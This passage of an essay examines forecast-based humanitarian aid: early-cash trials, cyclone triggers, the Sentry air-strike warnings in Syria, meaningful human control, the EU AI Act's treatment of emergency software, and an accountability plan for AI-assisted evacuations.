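The social theorist Jon Elster compared such commitments to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster later became more sceptical about applying this comparison to politics, where people who claim to bind themselves are often binding others. That criticism is fair for some triggers. Officials in Dhaka and Geneva approve a protocol but will not be in the village when it applies, and the volunteers who will be there may have had no part in writing it.

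Those volunteers may have information that the forecast lacks. In Oishida, the district leader who saw debris in the river understood the danger without a model. A trigger can use such knowledge. In Nigeria, the International Rescue Committee built a flood-monitoring platform that combined local communities' knowledge with weather, river and satellite data. Local reports can also be wrong, or self-interested if a village leader knows that reporting high water brings cash. It seems safest to let local reports start preparations that do little harm if the hazard does not strike, but to require more evidence before they stop help that a forecast has released.

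Any trigger also leaves people out. About 35 million people live in Bangladesh's 19 coastal districts, but the protocol covers only 14 districts and has money to warn 150,000 people. A union expected to lose 24% of its household assets gets nothing. Defenders can reply that every budget leaves some people out, and that these people would have received no early help without the protocol either. This defence works only if the money is additional, because if donors cut ordinary relief to pay for protocols, the people left out lose help they would have had.

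Triggers also become outdated as rivers shift, people move and weather services change their models. Under the IFRC's policy, the Red Crescent revises the protocol after each activation, or after five years if there is none. A trigger set too high could therefore go unrevised until 2029 because it is never met. A storm such as Remal, which met another group's trigger but not the Red Crescent's, would be a good reason to review the protocol sooner.

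A trigger can stop a politician from delaying the money, but people still have to open the shelters, and they may not be available. After Bangladesh's government changed in 2024, local disaster committees became inactive, so the Red Crescent could not brief them that year and had to postpone a rehearsal in 2025.

### What early cash achieved

The best-known evidence comes from WFP's payments along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, studied in *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026). On 4 July 2020, river models forecast a more than 50% chance of a flow seen about once in five years, and WFP began checking its lists of poor households. On 11 July, the forecast water level exceeded the official danger level by more than 85 centimetres, and WFP committed to paying. It sent 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks' food, to each of 23,434 households, mostly before the water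 peaked in their villages.

WFP had time to contract only one mobile-money company, bKash, so it paid the households on its lists whose bKash accounts worked rather than choosing recipients at random. Households on the same lists that had no account, or whose accounts were dormant or wrongly recorded, received nothing and became the comparison group. Pople and colleagues surveyed 9,038 households by phone 10 to 12 weeks later. The figures for households sent cash are the comparison group's figures plus the estimated effect of the payment.

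| Outcome | No early cash | Sent early cash |
|---|---|---|
| Took any step to prepare | 53% | 59% |
| Evacuated members of the household | 30% | 33% |
| Evacuated livestock | 17% | 21% |
| Bought food before the peak | 38% | 42% |
| Children ate three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The last result is the largest but the least certain, because it comes from a smaller survey that asked people to recall the flood five months later. The study could not compare early cash with the same amount paid afterwards, because nobody in it received late cash. About 30% of the comparison group evacuated without help, so WFP had to pay about 30 households for each additional household that evacuated someone.

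The cause of that small rise is also unclear. The payment may have acted partly as a warning, since only 60% of the comparison group remembered any warning and recipients were slightly more likely to remember one. Recipients also had a little more schooling, and when Pople and colleagues looked only at people with no schooling, the effect on preparation was no longer statistically significant, though this halved the sample. People who received the cash more days before the peak did not take more steps to prepare. If they had, that would have suggested that the money itself made the difference.

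*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials, in Nepal and Bangladesh, that compared early cash with late cash. Several of the researchers work for WFP, but random assignment makes the comparison much more reliable. In Nepal in 2022, the researchers assigned 138 villages to receive about $115 per household either soon after the flood peak or about six weeks after it. In Bangladesh in 2024, they assigned 300 villages to receive about $41 per household two days before the peak, or one or two months after it.

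A few weeks after the flood, households that got cash early scored about 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and were 4.2 percentage points more likely to eat acceptably well. They also reported less depression and more satisfaction with their lives. These differences disappeared once the other households had been paid, so the early group was better off for some weeks and no worse off later. This is a good reason to pay early, though the gain is modest and a single small payment is unlikely to make a family secure.

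In another randomised trial, in Nigeria, households paid before a flood took more steps to adapt, invested more in productive assets and relied less on harmful measures such as selling belongings than households paid afterwards, according to the International Rescue Committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023). But the International Rescue Committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners* reports that the later group was paid in November 2022, about two months late, and that the final survey took place in December. The later group had little time to invest its money, so the trial probably overstates the advantage of paying early. Both groups ate much better than before, according to FSN Network's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes*.

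### Does cash help people leave?

These trials provide little evidence about evacuation. Christian and colleagues mainly measured diet and mental health, and they warned both groups of the flood, so their comparison cannot show what a warning achieves. In Nepal, even the early payments came after the flood's peak, too late to pay for a ride to safety before it. WFP's *Coordinated Anticipatory Action for Flood Emergency in Nepal 2024* (2025), which monitored a later operation, reports that early cash and messages helped households evacuate safely. But such surveys usually rely on recipients' accounts of what they did, and cannot show how many would have left without the money.

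The floods also differed from the emergencies in which evacuation matters most. Along the Jamuna in 2020, water stayed high for more than a month, and people could move in stages. A family on the coast has to reach a shelter before a cyclone arrives, perhaps at night, and may need a boat more than money on a phone. Cash could still help a family that needs to pay for transport or fears losing a week's wages. The cyclone protocol's mix of trucks, food and space for animals seems better suited to a fast storm, but nobody has tested it as carefully as cash.

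Pople and colleagues point out that if a forecast flood does not arrive, cash sent in advance still benefits the poor households that received it. A needless evacuation has no such benefit, so evidence that early cash helps does not justify an equally low trigger for moving people.

### Four humanitarian principles

Aid agencies commonly commit to humanity, impartiality, neutrality and independence. They should relieve suffering wherever it occurs, help according to need alone, take no side in a conflict and keep their decisions free from others' political or military aims.

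The principle of humanity favours acting on a forecast, because an agency that waits for proof of hunger it could have prevented lets people suffer for the sake of certainty. But the same principle limits how strictly an agency should follow its trigger. If a dangerous forecast comes 29 hours before a cyclone instead of the required 30, staff with trucks and biscuits can hardly refuse to help because the forecast came an hour late. The Red Crescent was right to look for other money before Cyclone Mocha.

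A trigger applies one standard to everybody, but that standard may not match need. The cyclone protocol does fairly well because it measures damage as a share of what households own, so a poor village can qualify with smaller monetary losses than a rich one. WFP's 2020 programme did less well. It contacted about 38,000 households and paid 23,434. Many of the others missed out because of a dormant account, although they were on the same list and in the same villages. A 2024 census in part of the area found that 80% of bKash accounts among the poorest were active, against 83% overall, so relying on bKash alone may slightly disadvantage the poorest.

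WFP could have looked for another way to pay the people it couldn't reach, but that would have delayed help for everyone else. It could reasonably pay those it could reach and then follow up with the others. WFP also chose sites for the later trials partly because the European Commission's flood forecasting system covered them. A village on a river with no usable forecast cannot meet any trigger, however poor the village is, which is a reason to keep some money outside these schemes.

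An aid agency's independence depends on who controls the forecast. If only a government's weather service can trigger the release of money, officials can block it by withholding a signal. The cyclone protocol reduces that risk by accepting Indian forecasts. The Bangladesh Red Crescent still works closely with the government, which runs the evacuation. This cooperation is sensible in a storm, when both want people in shelters, but much more dangerous in a civil war, when people may need shelter because of the government.

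### Forecasts of displacement

Researchers also forecast how many people will flee conflict. The Danish Refugee Council's Foresight model uses machine learning to estimate displacement from whole countries one to three years ahead. In Somalia, the UN refugee agency's Project Jetson, which began in 2017, included goat prices in its data because families about to flee sell goats that would not survive the journey, which lowers the price.

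A yearly figure for a whole country might justify buying tents or hiring staff, but an agency cannot use it to decide which village to help, still less which one to move. Wars are also harder than floods to predict from past cases, because the people who cause displacement can change their plans, even in response to the forecast itself. A commander who learns that agencies expect families to flee along a certain road can close it. A neighbouring government could use the same forecast to close its border before the families arrive.

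Acting on such a forecast can also threaten an agency's neutrality. Sending food to one district because a model predicts that the army will attack it is in effect a public accusation, and the army may respond by denying the agency access. An agency can reduce this risk by keeping the forecast private and placing supplies where they would be useful in several outcomes. But if the forecast is private, residents cannot see or challenge the reason for the agency's choice.

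### Sentry, the air-strike warning in Syria

Sentry, which the company Hala Systems first deployed in Syria in 2016, gave civilians minutes of warning before air strikes. Observers reported aircraft through a phone app, and sensors hidden on trees and tall buildings picked up engine noise. Software compared these reports with earlier attacks, estimated the chance of a strike, and projected the likely target and time. The South China Morning Post's *The secret app known as 'Sentry'* reports that these projections went out immediately over social media. Sirens sounded in the streets, and lights flashed in hospitals to warn doctors of possible casualties.

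The warning gave people more than eight minutes, according to *Hala Systems*, a page by Humanitarian Grand Challenge, one of the system's funders. If an official had taken two minutes to approve each alert, people would have lost up to a quarter of that time. For most people, a false alarm meant a short wait in a basement, so a fully automatic trigger was easier to justify here than for an order to leave town. But people might take silence to mean they were safe when an aircraft had approached from somewhere without observers.

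There is some evidence that Sentry saved lives. The company estimated that it reduced casualty rates by 20% to 27% in 2018, according to Vision of Humanity's *Start up on a mission to save lives in conflict zones*. One founder, the former American diplomat John Jaeger, told AFP that 27% fewer people died in air strikes where Sentry operated, but admitted that reliable statistics were hard to find. *Hala Systems Outcome Case Study* (2023), published by the funder Humanitarian Grand Challenge, lists fewer casualties among the benefits and rates the impact "very good". The company, its founder and its funder all had an interest in the system's success. Places with Sentry may also have had more basements and rescue workers, or suffered different kinds of attack, so its true effect could be smaller.

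Sentry fits the principle of humanity better than that of neutrality. Britain, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands funded it, according to *Air raid warning tech gives Syrians life-saving minutes*, an AFP story in Arab News, and The Fiji Times adds the United States. The White Helmets, a rescue organisation in opposition-held areas, helped run the sirens. All five governments belonged to the US-led coalition against the Islamic State group, whose strikes also killed civilians, but Sentry did not warn of those strikes. AFP attributes the gap to the system's need for people on the ground, and there is no evidence that the funders asked for it. But people under coalition bombs needed warnings as much as people in Idlib did, and the gap made it easier to regard Sentry as one side's system.

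Warning civilians is not in itself taking sides. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that covers wars between states protects warning and evacuation as civil-defence tasks. Fighters may also hear the siren and take cover, but that is true of every public warning and is a poor reason to leave children in the same street unwarned. To run such a system, a humanitarian agency would still need observers on every side and funders who were not parties to the war, and in Syria it might have found neither.

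An agency should be much more reluctant to let a similar projection trigger the evacuation of a town. Families can leave a basement once the aircraft have gone, but if they leave town, they may find soldiers in their homes and the road back closed. If the attackers want the town empty, they could get the agency to evacuate it by flying over it often enough.

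## What would make delegation accountable?

The Bangladesh Red Crescent lets a forecast trigger the release of trucks and food, which people can refuse. Letting software choose which streets a town evacuates first is a more serious kind of delegation. The mayor's signature does little to make that choice accountable, because people with only minutes to decide mostly approve whatever is on the screen. Philosophers have faced the same problem with weapons that choose their own targets, and they judge accountability less by the signature than by what people did beforehand.

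### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. They intended the conditions to apply to other machines too, such as self-driving cars.

One condition, which they call tracking, is that the whole system, people and software together, must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. A tester can check this by changing a fact and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes with it. They give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies perfectly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

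The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designed or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. That person need not be present when the system acts.

Suppose a wildfire is 90 minutes from a town. Software recommends clearing the northern district now and the southern one in 45 minutes, and the commander has three minutes to accept or reject the plan. A care home in the south needs an hour to load its buses, so the plan leaves it 15 minutes short. If the software has no data on the care home, it would recommend the same plan whether or not the home existed, so it does not track the home's need for more time. The commander could correct the plan if she knew about the buses, but she would have to notice the omission within three minutes, and nothing on the screen would indicate it.

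The plan also fails the tracing condition. The vendor's engineers know that the software ignores care homes, but they have never heard of this one. The commander knows that people will blame her, but she doesn't know what the software leaves out. The condition requires one person to understand both the software's limits and the responsibility for relying on it. The town's emergency planner could have understood both if she had tried the software on the southern district before the fire season.

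An automatic siren can satisfy both conditions even while everyone is asleep. The planner who set its trigger level would have to know how fast the stream rises and how long the slowest residents need to leave, and accept responsibility for that choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise argue that a person need not always approve each attack at the last moment. This makes their account useful for evacuations, where officials often have time to deliberate before an emergency but not during it.

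A system can meet the conditions for meaningful control and still be unjust. For example, a council might knowingly have its software protect the most expensive houses first.

### What aid agencies have promised

Humanitarian organisations have written several rules that cover parts of this problem. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, has a peer review framework for predictive analytics. An agency or developer documents its model, and outside experts assess whether it is technically sound and ethically acceptable for its purpose. This is a good way to catch a model that ignores care homes. But the review is voluntary and covers only the model and the plan for using it, so it cannot help staff whose data feed fails during a storm.

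The International Committee of the Red Cross published an AI policy in 2024 that commits it to principles such as avoiding harm, being transparent and keeping people responsible. The policy governs the committee's own work and does not bind the Bangladesh Red Crescent, which is a separate organisation. Even if it did, it would not cover the cyclone protocol, because the protocol's forecasts come mainly from conventional models. A badly chosen trigger leaves out the same villages whether or not AI produced the forecast, so agencies would do better to write rules for projections in general.

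The Core Humanitarian Standard, which many aid agencies have adopted voluntarily, commits them to giving people a safe way to report concerns and complaints, and to addressing those reports. It is the only one of the three instruments that the people affected can use themselves. For example, a family on the Jamuna could complain that it received no cash because its bKash account was dormant. However, the agency usually judges complaints about its own conduct, and a family can hardly complain about a trigger it was never told about.

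A small group of experts wrote SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025) in under six months, after the European Commission's emergency centre asked for scientific advice on the subject. The review concludes that AI does well at standardised tasks with plenty of data but is so far poorly suited to new situations and moral trade-offs. On that view, people should decide whether to move a care home, and should be especially wary of the software when a river is higher than ever before. The review's advice is not binding. Its policy options include clarifying who is legally responsible when public bodies and companies work together, which suggests that the experts thought the present law was unclear.

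### Does the EU AI Act cover evacuation advice?

The EU's AI Act can bind towns. Its strictest rules, apart from outright bans, apply to AI that it classes as high-risk. Makers of these systems must test and document them and build in automatic logs. Organisations that use them must appoint competent overseers who know about automation bias and can override the system. Public bodies must also assess the effects on people's rights before using one, and anyone seriously harmed by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation. A town has duties as a user even if a vendor runs the software. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the test in the Commission's guidance on another part of the Act is who takes responsibility for deciding to use a system, and that technical control is not required.

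The European Union (2024) included emergency services in the Act's list of high-risk uses. The entry covers AI for classifying emergency calls and for dispatching first responders, such as police, firefighters and medical aid, or deciding where they go first. It does not mention evacuation orders. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives examples that help to classify the tools a town might use.

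| Tool | Likely status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI that models how a wildfire may spread | Not high-risk | Example in the draft |
| AI that recommends where to send crews during a wildfire | High-risk, though staff decide | Example in the draft |
| AI that helps place crews before a probable flood, subject to a commander's approval | Exempt, as preparation | Example in the draft |
| AI that recommends telling a district to leave | Probably not high-risk | Inference |
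| AI that also assigns buses and police to each district | Probably high-risk | Inference |
| A siren with a fixed water level | Probably not AI at all | Inference |

Software that only recommends evacuation orders probably falls outside the entry, because telling residents to leave does not dispatch anyone. One could argue otherwise, since the draft says that first responders may include organisations that carry out evacuations, and an order usually sends police and buses to the same streets. But under the draft, forecasting software is covered only if its maker specifically intends it to decide when or where responders go. A vendor could avoid coverage by stating that its software advises on orders and that the commander decides where crews go. The strict rules might then not apply to AI that advises a mayor to keep 10,000 people at home, even though they would apply to AI that chooses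 which of two callers gets the first ambulance.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that a commander's approval does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The exemption for placing crews in advance applies only if the system does just preparatory work. This makes sense for crews, but the same advice could become decisive if the flood came early and nobody had time to reassess it.

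The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines will not be binding even when final, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft on 12 November 2026.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet either, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of uses that includes emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Most of the technical standards that would help makers comply were still unfinished in October 2026.

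Systems already in use on the starting date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, written before the postponement became law, gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' systems, whether or not their design changes. If that date stands, a town that installs a dispatch tool in November 2027 could run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the rules apply. The town could require the vendor to accept the same duties by contract much sooner.

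### What happened when a town logged every recommendation

*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes Climate RADAR, a system that combines weather, flood and population data into a risk score and uses a language model to turn the score into advice for residents and officials. During a pilot in one municipality, staff asked who would be responsible if the AI's advice was wrong. The system logged the time, model version and data sources for every recommendation. Lim reports that this increased trust among the staff, who gave an average rating of 4.4 out of 5.

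The finding is plausible but weak. Lim does not say how many staff gave ratings, and did not compare staff who had the log with staff who did not. The pilot was short and covered only flash floods and heatwaves. In a separate study of 52 people, trust rose from 3.38 to 4.41, but participants compared the whole system with ordinary methods, so the log may have contributed little to the increase. Higher trust may also lead staff to check the system less. The log is most useful to an investigator trying to find out whether the mayor saw the 1% figure before or after the gauge failed.

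Lim also proposes rules for a future version that could act alone, but only if its estimate was fairly certain, the potential harm was low and it had not reached its message limits. Otherwise a person would decide. The present design already requires a person's approval for a citywide siren. These rules would keep people in charge of large evacuations, but would also leave them the most uncertain cases, where they may be most tempted to rely on the system.

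One of the limits is that warnings may go to at most 20% of the people at risk in the first two minutes. That reduces the damage from a false alarm, but in a flash flood the others may need those minutes. Somebody also has to choose who is warned first, and Lim gives no rule for doing so.

In one comparison, 63% of older participants carried out the recommended action in time, against 78% of participants overall. After the developers simplified the wording and added pictures and directions to shelters, the figures rose to 75% and 80%. A town therefore cannot assume that a message its staff understand will work for the residents who most need it.

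### Before the storm

To see what an accountable arrangement would involve, suppose the invented town from the earlier examples uses AI flood software and has a care home and one stream without a gauge.

An evacuation plan should name the person who decides and two deputies, and let the first deputy order an evacuation if the mayor doesn't answer her phone within five minutes. It should also name whoever maintains the gauges, chose the software and staffs the phones, so that the mayor isn't blamed for everyone's mistakes. Some capable people may refuse a job if they could be named as responsible for a disaster. But if the plan names no one, an official can benefit from being absent, as the Ahr valley and Valencia cases suggest.

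The town should publish the probability of a flood at which it will evacuate, along with the harms it used to calculate that threshold. On the earlier figures, an evacuation kills 2 people, a flood kills 100 if everyone stays, and leaving saves 80 of them, so the threshold is 2.5%. The town could also spend five minutes checking the projection, for example by phoning people who live beside the river. Suppose the check cancels half of the needless evacuations and none of the necessary ones, but the delay reduces the number of people saved by leaving from 80 to 75.

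| Chance of flood | Expected deaths if people stay | If they leave at once | If the town checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 5 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 17% | 17 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 30% | 30 | 8 | 8.8 |

Checking first is best when the model's reading is between about 1.4% and 17%. Above 17%, the mayor should order people out without waiting. The town can publish both thresholds, one for sending somebody to look and one for leaving at once. This largely answers the complaint that human judgement causes delay, because the plan requires a check only when it is worth the time. A moderate error in the model also becomes less dangerous, since the town would send somebody to look whether the reading was 2% or 5%. The care home needs its own thresholds because moving its residents is far more dangerous.

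If a town publishes its evacuation threshold and a flood then kills people on a night when the projected risk was 1%, their families will have a document showing that the town had decided in advance to keep people at home at that level. A council that fears this might choose a threshold so low that the evacuations kill more people than the floods. If the town also publishes the expected deaths from both evacuation and flooding, the mayor can at least show why she did not order everyone out whenever there was some risk of a flood.

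Someone independent should test the software on the town's own floods, using only the data that was available at the time of each flood. SAPEA warns that a system that works in one river basin may fail in another. But a town with three serious floods in forty years has too few to show whether a 2.5% forecast is accurate, and the test may cost more than a small town can afford. The tester should therefore concentrate on how the software fails and list the streams, roads and care homes that it leaves out. Towns on the same river can share the cost. If a town can afford either a test or a gauge on the unmeasured stream, but not both, the gauge may be the better purchase, and the town can use the software only to prepare.

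Residents should be able to question the thresholds and the order in which districts leave, and the council should have to answer in writing before the flood season. But public meetings tend to attract people with free evenings and property to protect. Hotel owners may want a higher threshold, and a majority might vote to send the buses to their own street. Staff should visit the people who need help to leave, and no vote should reduce the time those people get. Residents' questions can improve the plan, as at Waikōloa, but the council remains responsible for it.

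### During the storm

The mayor should be able to override the software in either direction. Experiments on human sign-off suggest that people often override good advice, so an unlimited right to do so could lead to deaths. A missed flood is much worse for this town than a needless evacuation, so one person should be able to order an evacuation despite a low forecast, but two should have to agree to keep people at home when the forecast is above 17%. If the second person cannot be reached within a minute, the evacuation order goes out. The mayor should also have to cite information the model lacks, such as a report from the stream, and not just a feeling that the forecast is too high.

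The plan must also cover what to do when data stop arriving, because missing data can be a sign of a flood. Suppose 2% of storm nights bring a flood, and the river gauge fails on 40% of flood nights but on only 5% of other storm nights. Out of 1,000 storm nights, it fails on 8 of the 20 with a flood and 49 of the 980 without one. A gauge failure therefore raises the chance of a flood from 2% to 8/57, or about 14%, and the town should start its check at once.

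A rule like this will send people out to check rivers on many nights when the only problem is a loose cable, and they may be in danger. Calling residents who can see the water avoids some of that risk. Without a rule, officials have to improvise, as they did with SPEEDI. A rule written in advance could have required them to use the wind direction even without the release data.

The software should automatically log the time, its version, its inputs and what the mayor saw. She should add one spoken sentence giving her decision and reason, even when she decides to do nothing. In the Eaton Fire, a shared log might also have shown commanders the paramedics' report.

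Record-keeping can make officials defensive. If the mayor knows that a court may hear the recording, she may follow the model because that choice is easiest to defend, or have the real discussion on a private phone. Aviation has a partial solution. Its accident investigators look for causes and do not assign blame, and international rules limit other uses of cockpit recordings. A town could let courts use the automatic log but protect what officials tell a safety inquiry, unless a judge finds good reason to think that someone lied or was reckless. Victims' families would lose some evidence but would be more likely to learn what happened.

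### After the storm

Any death should lead to an inquiry, and neither the town nor the vendor should choose its members. Otherwise people will have the same reason to doubt its findings as they had to doubt the Citygate review in Los Angeles County. Needless evacuations should also lead to a review, but two pages would usually be enough, since the town may have dozens of these evacuations for each real flood and could not afford a full inquiry every time.

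Hindsight is a harder problem because everyone on the inquiry knows how the night ended. The town could send logs from several nights, with names and dates removed, to emergency managers in another region, who would say what they would have done each night before learning which one ended in a flood. This would also test decisions that nobody complained about, including those where the mayor ignored a warning and was lucky.

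The town should then send each household an explanation of what the forecast was, what the town did and why, and what remains unknown. The town's lawyers may advise it to say nothing, in case a court treats the letter as a confession. The law can reduce that fear, as in England and Wales, where a 2006 act provides that an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence. A vendor may object that its forecasts are trade secrets, so the contract should give the town the right to publish them.

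Finally, people need a way to complain to someone outside the town hall, and to receive help without first proving that an official was at fault. Survivors of a missed flood need money for housing and funerals within days, and they should keep the right to sue if they accept it. People the town evacuated needlessly should get a fixed payment for lost wages, transport and animal care.

These payments could make evacuations less safe if the town has to fund them. Paying €100 to each of 5,000 people after a needless evacuation would cost €500,000. Just above the 2.5% threshold, with no checks beforehand, the town could pay that up to 39 times for each real flood, or €19.5 million. A mayor who had to take this from the school budget would be tempted to wait for a more certain forecast, so a national fund should pay most of it. The town could contribute a small share, since the mayor would have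 less reason to avoid needless evacuations if the fund paid everything.
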